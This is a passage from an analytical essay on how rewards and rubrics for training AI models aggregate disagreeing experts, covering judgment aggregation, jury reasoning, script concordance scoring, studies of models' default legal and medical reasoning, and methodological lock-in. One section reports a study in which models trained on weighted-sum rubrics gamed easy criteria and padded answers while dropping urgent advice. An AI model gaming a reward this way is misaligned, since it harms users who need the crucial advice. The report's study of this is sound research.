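A better voting rule won't fix this unless the developer gives something up. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. As Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) explain in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, the theorem applies to sets of logically connected claims such as the three in the contract case. The conditions are:

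- **Universal domain.** The rule works for any combination of judgments, provided that each judge is consistent and takes a view on every claim.
- **Completeness.** For every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its denial.
- **Consistency.** The claims that the group accepts can all be true together.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which judge cast which vote.
- **Systematicity.** If the same judges accept two claims, the group must treat the claims alike, even when they come from different cases.

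The contract case shows why the conditions conflict when there are three judges. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of votes for a claim matters. "Valid", "broken" and "not liable" each have two votes. If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three and contradicts itself. Otherwise, it doesn't accept "valid", so by completeness it must accept "not valid", which has one vote. One vote is then enough, so the group must also accept "liable", which has one vote and contradicts "not valid".

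Grandi identifies the sets of claims on which majority voting never produces a contradiction. Roughly, each logical link must involve no more than two claims, as in "if the truck is a vehicle, the rule bars it" or "the contract cannot be both valid and void". Contradictions become possible when two reasons jointly lead to a conclusion, as they do in most legal and medical arguments.

Courts and theorists have two simple solutions, and each violates one of the conditions. Under the premise-based procedure, the group votes on the reasons and derives the verdict from them, so the defendant is liable. This violates systematicity because votes on the verdict no longer count. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the verdict, so the defendant is not liable. This violates completeness because the group takes no position on the reasons.

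A developer faces much the same choice between a process reward and an outcome reward. The premise-based procedure is more attractive if the model has to justify its answers, but it gives experts a reason to mark strategically. For example, Judge 2 thinks the defendant broke the contract but opposes liability, and could block it by voting "not broken". Endriss and colleagues proved that working out when such a manipulation will succeed can be computationally very hard, but they warn that this difficulty may offer little protection in practice.

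Slavkovik (2016) observes in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* that people outside courts rarely vote on a list of connected claims and prefer to talk until they agree. Discussion can also help panels of AI models. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several language models look for faulty steps in a piece of reasoning. Under a majority vote, four mixed panels caught just 38 to 63% of the faulty steps, although the steps they flagged were usually faulty. The researchers also tried counting every step that any model flagged. On two panels, a moderated discussion caught about as many faulty steps as this method, or more, and its flags were correct more often, by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points.

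A majority vote therefore discards many correct objections that only a minority noticed. But *Reasoning Jury* measures performance against known errors, and an objection from a rival school isn't a known error. A textualist and a purposivist could discuss the truck at length and still disagree, and a moderator would have to choose between them.

### Counting heads in court

Courts have long combined the views of disagreeing experts by counting votes. Stein (2018) criticises the practice in *Law and the Epistemology of Disagreements*. In one example, twelve jurors convict a defendant of bank robbery. Six believe a passerby's testimony and think the cashier unreliable, while the other six think the reverse. American criminal procedure accepts this verdict because the jurors agree on the result. If ten jurors believed the passerby and two believed neither witness, the judge would have to declare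 a mistrial. Stein argues that the prosecution's case is stronger in the second situation, where ten people accept the same evidence. Stein would therefore require jurors to agree on their reasons as well.

An outcome reward has the same weakness as the bottom-line rule. It gives full marks to two opinions that permit the welded truck, even if the experts behind each reject the other's reasoning. Under Stein's remedy, jurors could still convict if they all agreed that at least one of the two witnesses was telling the truth, without agreeing on which, so the remedy is not equivalent to simply rewarding each step. A rubric could use a similar criterion, such as "gives a sufficient reason from either the text or the purpose", but a strict textualist would not accept a reason from purpose as sufficient.

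Stein also argues that a dissent is evidence that the majority may be wrong. If two equally informed and competent people reach different answers, each has some reason to be less confident. A 5–4 Supreme Court ruling should therefore carry less weight as a precedent than a unanimous one and be easier to reconsider. A developer could apply this idea by multiplying a reward by the margin of the vote as a fraction of all votes. A 10–0 vote would count in full, while a 6–4 vote would be weighted by (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. The model would learn less from disputed judgments, though it would still learn the majority's side.

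Stein's example is a dispute over whether to read a law by its text or its purpose. In *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey* (1991), the Supreme Court decided whether a law that let winners of civil rights cases recover "a reasonable attorney's fee" also covered the cost of expert witnesses. Six justices said no, and Scalia, writing for them, pointed out that many other statutes mention experts' fees separately. The three dissenters argued that Congress wanted to encourage such lawsuits, and that leaving out the experts would defeat this purpose. Congress amended the law later that year to cover experts' fees, which Stein takes as a sign that the dissenters may have been right about what Congress had intended.

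This argument applies to rival schools only if they are trying to answer the same question. Stein thinks they usually are, since textualism and most forms of purposivism both aim to discover a statute's true meaning. But a textualist could concede that Congress would have wanted to cover the experts and still say that the words didn't. On that view, a dissenting purposivist is applying a different standard, so the dissent is no evidence that the textualist has made a mistake. Stein accepts that the theory has little to offer when people disagree about what the law ought to be.

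Stein does not recommend a compromise between rival methods either. Suppose two equally trained surgeons disagree about how to operate, and one of them is right. If each used the other's method on every second patient, half of all the patients would get the wrong operation, whereas if each followed their own judgment, patients could soon tell from the results which surgeon to choose. This is a good argument against averaging methods in medicine, where outcomes are often visible. It is much weaker in law, where nobody can check an interpretation of a statute against a visible outcome.

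### Partial credit for minority answers

Medical educators have a scoring method that gives credit to a minority without averaging. In a script concordance test, a candidate reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then receives a new piece of information. The candidate says how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts has already answered the question, and the usual formula is

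credit = votes for the chosen option / votes for the most popular option.

Suppose six of ten panellists chose −1, three chose 0 and one chose +1. A candidate gets 6/6 = 1 point for choosing −1, 3/6 = 0.5 for 0, 1/6 ≈ 0.17 for +1, and nothing for either of the other two options.

If the ten lawyers voted for their favorite answer about the truck, this formula would give T a score of 1, P a score of 4/6 = 0.67 and M a score of 0. This is the only rule so far that places P above M, because it counts only first choices. It suits a developer who values each school's best argument more than a compromise.

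Critics such as Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) object that the formula treats every disagreement on the panel as legitimate. The panellist who chose +1 may have had a good reason or may have misread the question, but a candidate who gives the same answer gets 0.17 either way. The critics also showed that candidates can raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale, which fewer experts choose.

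In training, the formula also protects a minority less than it seems to. A model can earn full marks on every question by choosing the panel's most popular answer, and it loses marks whenever it chooses another, so training it to maximise this score would teach it to predict the majority. The credit for P helps P only while the other answers in the group score lower. Once the model writes mostly T and P, training will make P less frequent.

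Researchers have so far used script concordance mainly to test language models. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) include a public set of such questions in *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical benchmarks. Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *ER-Reason* that when McCoy and colleagues tried four leading models on 750 such questions, the models consistently did worse than expert clinicians and considerably worse than they did on standard multiple-choice tests. The low scores might mean that the models update their beliefs badly, but a model that reasoned competently by a method the panel didn't share would also lose points, because the score measures agreement with the panel.

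Mehandru and colleagues wrote questions from the records of real emergency patients. Two emergency physicians answered each question independently, and their answers matched exactly only 52.6% of the time. A third physician settled the disagreements, and that ruling became the correct answer. A model is penalized a quarter of the maximum for each point its answer is from the correct one on the scale. This method gives credit for near misses, while the original gives credit for opinions that some experts hold. If two physicians disagree because one trusts a mechanism and the other wants trial evidence, the third physician's method determines which of them the model should imitate.

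### When easy points make up for a missed decision

A rubric has to combine its criteria as well as its graders' marks, and combining the criteria with a weighted sum can do serious damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained small language models to answer medical questions, with a judge model checking each answer against a list of typically 20 to 30 criteria. It then measured two scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. "Coverage" was the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. "Appropriateness" was the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training and include, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

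With a weighted sum as the reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text. Two judge models that saw no rubric also chose the untrained model's medical answers more often, one in about two thirds of the decided comparisons and the other in nearly all.

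The researchers think this happens because easy criteria can make up for a hard one. Correctly deciding that a patient needs an ambulance may earn as many points as reminding them to drink water, but the reminder is much easier to write. To test this, they edited the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

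Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. If q_i is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 when it does not, the score for group k is the product of its criteria:

s_k = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n.

One failure makes the whole group worth nothing. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a "failure clause", a fault such as delaying urgent care that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. The researchers compared this with simpler changes:

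| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered slightly more. Cutting the length of the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so long answers were not the main cause. These results are good evidence that how criteria are combined matters, even when the criteria stay the same. But none of the rewards fully restored appropriateness. Points still add up across groups, so the model could still gain by adding material. The untrained model also scored well partly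 because it gave cautious answers, which failed most of the detailed criteria.

A language model measured appropriateness, and it agreed with physicians (0.62) nearly as much as they agreed with one another (0.65). Under a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science but rose by 16.0 in writing, which the researchers could not explain.

The arithmetic in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also applies to a rubric that combines criteria from two rival schools, though the paper did not study such schools. A rubric for the park question might have three textualist criteria and three purposivist ones, each worth one point. A shallow answer that mentions the dictionary and the safety of walkers, but never reaches a reasoned decision, meets two criteria from each school. A complete textualist argument meets only the three textualist criteria. Under a weighted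 sum, the shallow answer wins by 4/6 to 3/6. If a school's criteria earn points only when all three are met, the shallow answer scores 0 and the textualist argument scores 3/6, as would a complete purposivist one.

The result therefore depends heavily on how the developer forms the groups. If a group mixed the two schools' criteria, an answer would have to satisfy both schools, which may be impossible. No opinion in *King v. Burwell* could both rely on the collapse of the insurance markets, as Roberts did, and treat it as irrelevant, as Scalia did. Even groups that keep the schools apart can be too strict. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, recommend giving credit to valid alternative routes if they cover the same decisions. But if an answer must meet every criterion in a group to earn credit, a sound argument that skips one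 expected step gets none from that group.

Strict groups also leave the model with less to learn from. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, so training could not favor one answer over another. Partial credit within groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, and so did a single overall mark from the judge model. But a single mark leaves the weighing of text against purpose to the judge model instead of the developer. Giving each school a separate score would avoid combining their marks at this stage, though the developer would still need a way to train on several scores.

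## Which school's method do today's models use by default?

A model's default method is the way it reasons when nobody tells it which school to follow. Researchers have studied this mostly in law, usually by testing whether models decide cases like formalists or like realists. Formalists think judges should decide by legal rules alone, while realists think policy and the circumstances of a case also influence judges, and often should. Most of the models tested as judges lean toward formalism, but how strongly they lean varies with the model, the task and the instructions.

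### A war crimes appeal

In an experiment by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn, 31 US federal judges decided an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The main issue on appeal was whether a conviction required that the officer had directed this support specifically at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that did not require this, which favored affirming the conviction, and the others received one that did, which favored reversal.

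Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant's character, a difference they regarded as legally irrelevant. One version of the defendant regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while the other ridiculed the tribunal. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 91 students.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times in each of the four versions. The differences they report imply these rates of affirming the conviction:

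| | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Precedent favors affirming** | 98% | 92% | 65% |
| **Precedent favors reversing** | 76% | 60% | 86% |
| **Sympathetic defendant** | 90% | 77% | 56% |
| **Unsympathetic defendant** | 84% | 77% | 93% |

GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent and hardly at all to the defendant's character. The judges did the opposite, and even affirmed more often when the precedent favored reversal, though that difference was not statistically significant.

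GPT-4o was not a perfect formalist, since it affirmed 76% of the time when the precedent favored reversal. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have a bias toward affirming, because appeals courts affirm most decisions. It may also have learned in training that the 2004 precedent for reversal was out of date, since the tribunal rejected that precedent's view in 2014, in the ruling that served as the other precedent.

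GPT-4o resembled the students less in its reasons than in its verdicts. Students mentioned policy in 63% of their explanations, judges in 16% and GPT-4o in none. GPT-4o cited precedent 99% of the time, compared with just over 60% for both students and judges.

Posner and Saran reran the experiment 14 times with other models or randomness settings, and 12 of the reruns gave results closer to the students' than to the judges', though not always close. Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges' by about 59.

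A few reruns, including both with Llama 4 Scout, did show more leniency toward the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the cues because it had to work from summaries of the longest documents, but they also report that the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### A car accident and a damages cap

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. In the case they were given, a woman was badly injured while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

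Judges assigned to Wyoming had a firm rule to use the law of the state where the accident happened. Those assigned to South Dakota had a looser standard, which was to use the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took that to be the state where both people lived at the time. They also varied where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy.

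The judges chose the expected law 52% of the time. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, perhaps because it always favored the law of the state where both people lived.

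The judges' 52% combines two very different results: 10 of 13 judges (77%) chose the expected law under the Wyoming rule, and 22 of 48 (46%) did under the South Dakota standard. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one correct answer, since it also tells judges to consider where the injury happened. Some of those 48 judges may have been using the discretion the law gave them. The firmest comparison is therefore 100% against the judges' 77%, which is based on 13 judges.

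Other departures were plain mistakes. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who did not choose the expected law, 14 compared where the parties lived after the accident, when the driver had moved away, instead of when it happened. But some judges seem to have been avoiding the cap. Judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the expected law called for it in 46%, and two Wyoming judges avoided it by invoking a public policy exception. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation, though the sample is too small to confirm this.

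### Law or justice, text or purpose

A larger study suggests that the formalist lean depends on how the model interprets its task. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Katz and Zamir compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments used short written cases and produced about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced legal rules against justice in the individual case, but the models did not. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the rules.

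Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents had little effect. The models became somewhat less formalist when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what judges would do, but they remained far more rigid than the people.

Posner and Saran prompted the models to act as judges, and a model may interpret that as an instruction to follow the law. Their experiments therefore measure the models' default method in that role. The same model might reason differently when advising a client or discussing a law with a student.

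Formalism also differs from textualism, since a model that follows precedent might still read a statute by its purpose. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tested this more directly with four everyday rules, including a ban on vehicles in a park. In each case, someone violated the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. Another rule banned dogs from a restaurant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A well-behaved service dog violated only the wording, and a squawking parrot violated only the purpose.

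The researchers asked 115 people and several models how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule. Both the rule's wording and its purpose affected every model's answers, as they did the people's. In a later group of four models, wording had about twice the effect of purpose, so these models mixed the two methods but gave more weight to the text. The people in the study were laypeople, though, and lawyers might weigh the same rules differently.

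The tendency to favor the text may not carry over to other tasks, since the judge models that He and colleagues tested mostly interpreted rules for chatbots broadly.

### Naming a method

In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) tested whether naming a school changes a model's answer. They asked ChatGPT and Claude to decide two Supreme Court cases, *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, on abortion, and *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, on affirmative action in university admissions. When the prompt named no method, both models followed precedent, upholding abortion rights and affirmative action. They reached the same results when told to decide as liberal living constitutionalists. When told to apply originalism, both models overruled the precedents.

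The models' default answers matched their living constitutionalist answers, but a judge who relied only on precedent would have reached the same results. The match therefore does not show that the models use living constitutionalism by default. Both models also changed their answers when Coan and Surden presented standard counterarguments, so neither followed any method consistently.

Defaults can differ between models too. The Third Amendment bars the government from housing soldiers in a private home in peacetime without the owner's consent. Coan and Surden asked ChatGPT and Claude whether it also stops a state governor from moving into someone's home. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude answered yes, because the amendment protects homes from government intrusion. A user who saw only one answer might not notice that it depended on a choice of method.

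GPT-4o's decision was much harder to change in the war crimes appeal. Posner and Saran gave it Lon Fuller's "The Case of the Speluncean Explorers" (1949), in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide the case of explorers who killed and ate a companion while trapped. They asked it to predict how each judge would decide the appeal when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favored affirming. GPT-4o predicted that two would affirm, two would reverse and one would be unable to decide. But when told to apply each philosophy itself, it affirmed every time.

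When asked to reason as a realist, GPT-4o wrote that requiring "specific direction" would make it hard to prosecute people who enable war crimes from a distance. Posner and Saran regard this as a formalist decision with policy arguments added. They may be right, but a sincere realist could hold the same view, so the unchanged verdict does not prove that the model kept the same method. Originalism may also be easier to apply on request, because originalists have well-known positions on abortion and affirmative action, while realists have no well-known position on aiding war crimes.

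### Reasoning or remembering?

A model that has read about a case may repeat its result without using any method. The problem is clearest in LePhilBench, a test from *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It contains 220 opinions, a majority opinion and a dissent from each of 110 US Supreme Court cases. Three annotators with legal training answered fourteen questions about each opinion, such as whether it favors text or purpose and whether it treats constitutional meaning as fixed or evolving. They could also answer that it was hard to say.

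The annotators' overall agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.474. The question of text versus purpose was among the five with the highest agreement, between 76% and 81%, while formal versus substantive equality had the lowest, at 51%. So trained readers can often recognise a textualist opinion, even if judges mix their methods.

Zheng and colleagues then asked ten models to predict how an unnamed justice would answer the main legal question in each case. In one condition, the models received only the facts and the question. In the other, they also received a profile of the justice's leanings on the fourteen questions, drawn from earlier opinions.

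| | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on majority opinions** | 90.9% | 82.9% |
| **Accuracy on dissents** | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 50% | 61.7% |

The 50% accuracy follows from the design. Without a profile, a model receives the same input for the majority and the dissent, but their correct answers are opposite. If it gives the majority's answer in a share c of cases, its overall accuracy is (c + (1 − c)) / 2 = 1/2 for any c.

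Accuracy rose for every model when it was given a profile, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 71% and GPT-5.6-Luna only 52%. Most of the gain remained when the researchers removed the question about conservatism and liberalism, so the profiles were more than political labels. But the models still sided with the majority about 71% of the time, and their accuracy on dissents was worse than chance.

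Zheng and colleagues attribute the models' 91% agreement with the majority mostly to recall. Recall is the most likely explanation because the cases date from June 2025 or earlier and the models came out in 2026. Always giving the more common answer would have matched the majority only 57% of the time, and reasoning alone seems unlikely to pick the winning side so often in cases that divided the justices. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of which school's method the models use, especially since justices with very different methods wrote the majority opinions. A better test would use invented cases or cases decided after the models were trained.

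Memorization explains the other results less well. The real tribunal overturned the officer's conviction, but GPT-4o usually affirmed it. The models Coan and Surden tested upheld abortion rights and affirmative action after the Supreme Court had ruled against both. Nunes and colleagues wrote some of their scenarios after the first group of models had finished training, and those models still responded to both wording and purpose.

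For the accident case, Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 where the materials came from, and it could not identify the source. That is weaker evidence, because a model may learn from a text without being able to identify it.

### Fidelity to law, or lack of judgment?

A model's formalist tendency can be a strength. A defendant's remorse after a war does not show whether he aided its crimes, and a judge who ignores that remorse is treating like cases alike. Formalist models may also make fewer careless mistakes. In the war crimes experiment, three of the 31 judges recorded a decision that contradicted their own written reasons, and GPT-4o never did.

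Posner and Saran also discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will flee. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a statistical model of that risk could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. The model did better partly because many judges also considered the seriousness of the charge.

To a realist, the lean can also look like a lack of judgment, because legislators can't foresee every case and realists expect judges to depart from a rule when following it would be clearly unjust. Posner and Saran tend toward this reading because GPT-4o decided like the students. Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

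That argument is weaker than it sounds. Students may make poor judges because they have never run a trial or assessed a witness, not because they follow precedent. The professional judges' departures from the law don't look especially wise either, since many South Dakota judges misapplied the test of where the parties lived. The judges' reluctance to apply the damages cap is a better example of judgment, because it serves a recognisable idea of justice. A formalist would give GPT-5's opinion full marks, while a realist might prefer one that found a lawful way around the cap.

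Judges have more discretion in criminal sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The researchers treat that average as a rough proxy for the correct sentence. By that measure, a judge who always gave the average sentence would score perfectly, even when a case deserved unusual mercy.

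### Medicine and history

The closest medical test concerns values, not the dispute over trials and mechanisms. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will to prevent possible harm.

The researchers labelled how each option affects four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. They then estimated how much weight each physician or model gives to each value:

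log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J.

Here p is how often the physician or model chooses the first option. Each Δ measures how much better the first option serves a value than the second does, and each w is the weight to estimate. The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro gave it only 6.1 to 12.8%. The other eight models fell within the range of individual physicians, and the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. So the 12 models share no default. But the estimates depend on who labelled the options. When other physicians relabelled them, the top value changed for six of the 12 models.

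Each model was very consistent. The researchers asked it about every dilemma ten times, and a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the dilemmas. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so a reader might not realise how predictable the recommendation was.

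This comparison is not quite fair, because ten answers from one model are more like ten answers from one physician than ten answers from a panel. But if many patients consult the same model, they will all get advice that leans the same way, and the effects could grow over time. No comparable experiment has tested whether models favor randomised trials or biological mechanisms when the two conflict.

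Tests about history address the question even less directly. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) checks whether models repeat revisionist accounts of contested events. No professional historians helped build or run the test, and it compares narratives rather than ways of handling evidence. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that models' answers on disputed topics changed with the question's format and language (Romanian, Hungarian or Russian). The answers tended to follow the dominant history written in each language, and varied even when the researchers repeated the same question.

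A model's default on history questions may therefore depend more on the user's language than on any school's method. Neither study tests the kind of question that divided Browning and Goldhagen, which was how far to believe a killer's account of his own motives.

### Where the default comes from

None of these studies shows that process rewards caused the defaults, because they tested finished models and none compared a model before and after training on scored reasoning. Posner and Saran's main explanation is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Judicial opinions and textbooks mostly present what Posner and Saran call the "official story", in which judges simply apply the law. None of the 31 judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their reasons, although it seems to have influenced their decisions. A model trained on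 such opinions would learn the formalist reasons but not the other influences on the decisions.

Instructions are another possible cause, as Katz and Zamir's results suggest. Posner and Saran also think developers may have trained models to respect the rule of law.

In the accident experiment, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose the expected law in 75 to 100% of cases. Rewards might explain this, since developers often train such models with reinforcement learning. But GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 90% and beat two of them, and the best reasoning models were also newer and more capable in other ways. Nunes and colleagues found that giving a model more room to reason usually did not change how it applied a rule, although GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat more on the rule's purpose.

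Pretraining and process rewards may also teach a model the same habit. A developer who wrote a rubric from judges' published opinions would reward the reasons judges give in public, which are mostly formalist. A model trained on that rubric could look much like one that learned the habit from pretraining alone.

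## Could training make one school's method permanent?

A model's default method matters more if it also shapes the next generation of lawyers, doctors and models. If training rewards one school's reasoning, the model learns to reason that way. Practitioners and students who consult the model may pick up its reasoning, and what they write may become training data for the next model. The people and judge models that grade the next model may also have learned from the earlier one, and so favor the same school again. The school could then become entrenched through repetition alone, without reasoning better than its rivals.

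### How 60% becomes 96%

Suppose a model answers legal questions either as a textualist or as a purposivist, and let p be the textualist share. The graders have the same split, and each gives a point only to answers from their own school. A textualist answer then earns p points on average, and a purposivist one earns 1 − p. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the next textualist share is

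p′ = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

A 60% share rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69% after one round, then to 84% and 96%. Each round squares the odds, so even a 51% majority reaches 93% after six rounds. If the graders reward both schools equally, the share stays at 60%.

The first assumption is that a school's reward rises with its share. This is plausible because the usual script concordance formula gives credit by counting experts' votes, and human annotators tend to prefer familiar text. But graders usually give the other school some credit. If they give its answers 0.2 instead of 0, as in the example of the ten lawyers, a 60% share grows to 66% in the first round instead of 69%.

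A more doubtful assumption is that the whole profession follows the model. Suppose half of each round's writing and grading comes from people the model doesn't influence, who remain 60% textualist. The textualist share then levels off at 75%. The arithmetic also leaves out new evidence, legislation and any decision by the developer to change course. One round may take years if human graders must first be trained.

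The equal-reward case is doubtful too, for the opposite reason. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, proved that training is more likely to reinforce a correct answer the model already writes often than a rare one, even if both would earn the same reward. The model learns only from the answers it produces. If 4% of its answers used one school's method, a group of eight answers would include none of them about 72% of the time. A 60% majority could therefore grow even under a neutral rubric, though probably slowly at first, since both schools would appear in nearly every group.

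### From the reward to the model

The first link has the best evidence. TherapyGym's reward gave a small model the habits of cognitive behavioural therapy, and experiments in mathematics show how completely one style can displace another. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on worked solutions in several formats, then rewarded them for correct answers to primary-school word problems, whatever the format. The models quickly settled on a single format.

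In one run, a model began with 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another, more accurate format, which eventually took over. When the researchers doubled the first format's share of the training material, the model started with a similar split but settled on the first format, and its final accuracy was lower. In most runs, the most accurate format won. Training can therefore lead a model to the better method or to the one that was more common in its training material, and we can only tell which by checking its answers against an answer key.

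The narrowing can also happen early. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that the variety of reasoning in models that work with images and text dropped sharply in the first 20 training steps. These experiments all used problems with checkable answers. A model trained on legal rubrics might narrow faster, because the rubric can reward the method directly, but that is an inference.

### From the model to the profession

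Some judges already consult models. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, an insurance policy covered a contractor's "landscaping", and the contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote in a concurring opinion that he had asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He later did the same with "physically restrained". In a case about a dog left in a hot car, Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals used a model to test claims about common knowledge.

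*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses *Snell* to illustrate a wider problem it calls "ambiguity collapse", in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate readings without the deliberation people would normally use to choose. "Landscaping" could mean improving how land looks, maintaining plants or altering the ground. A judge would usually compare these readings and defend one in an opinion that others can criticise or appeal. A model asked whether the trampoline counted as landscaping confidently answered yes to some prompts and no to others.

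Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish two long-term risks. One is interpretive lock-in, in which people reuse an early reading until it becomes standard and is hard to reopen. The other is monoculture, in which different models all interpret a term the same way. Human institutions fix meanings too, but judges can slow the process by deciding a case on narrow grounds or declining to rule because a dispute isn't ready. The paper offers a taxonomy with examples and doesn't measure how often lock-in occurs.

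Models' answers may still be too unstable for one reading to become fixed. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and phrased each question in nine ways, such as swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes". The answers varied with the phrasing and the model, and they matched ordinary people's judgments moderately at best. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein also found that small changes to the prompt or settings could reverse a result.

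Although the answers varied, all nine phrasings asked how ordinary speakers would understand a word, which is a textualist's question. If judges get used to asking a model that question because it is quick, textualism could spread despite the inconsistent answers. *Snell* is no evidence that this has happened, since Newsom was already looking for the ordinary meaning.

Experiments on writing suggest that people take up a model's wording more readily than its way of thinking. Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays with and without help from a language model. Different people's essays became more alike when the model had been trained on human feedback, but not when it hadn't. The extra similarity came from the model's text, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. A lawyer who pastes in a model's argument gives that argument's school a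 larger share of the written record, even if the lawyer's own method hasn't changed.

### Back into training

Even a small set of documents can noticeably affect a model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data. Those stories were in the data used after pretraining, where developers choose the material and each document probably has more influence. A few thousand model-assisted court opinions might have much less effect among the vast amount of pretraining text.

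The last link in the loop, from the model to its graders, already exists where the grader is a model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews studies in which judge models preferred text they found easy to predict and favored models related to them by training data or descent. A judge model trained mostly on textualist opinions might therefore give textualist answers a small advantage that isn't in the rubric. However, the paper also found that training after the pretraining stage made models' writing more predictable but hardly changed their preferences as judges. This weakens the loop, because rewarding a model for textualist writing may not make it favor textualist answers when it grades.

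Human graders also use models. Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences, but this doesn't show whether the reviewers' standards changed.

### The lock-in hypothesis

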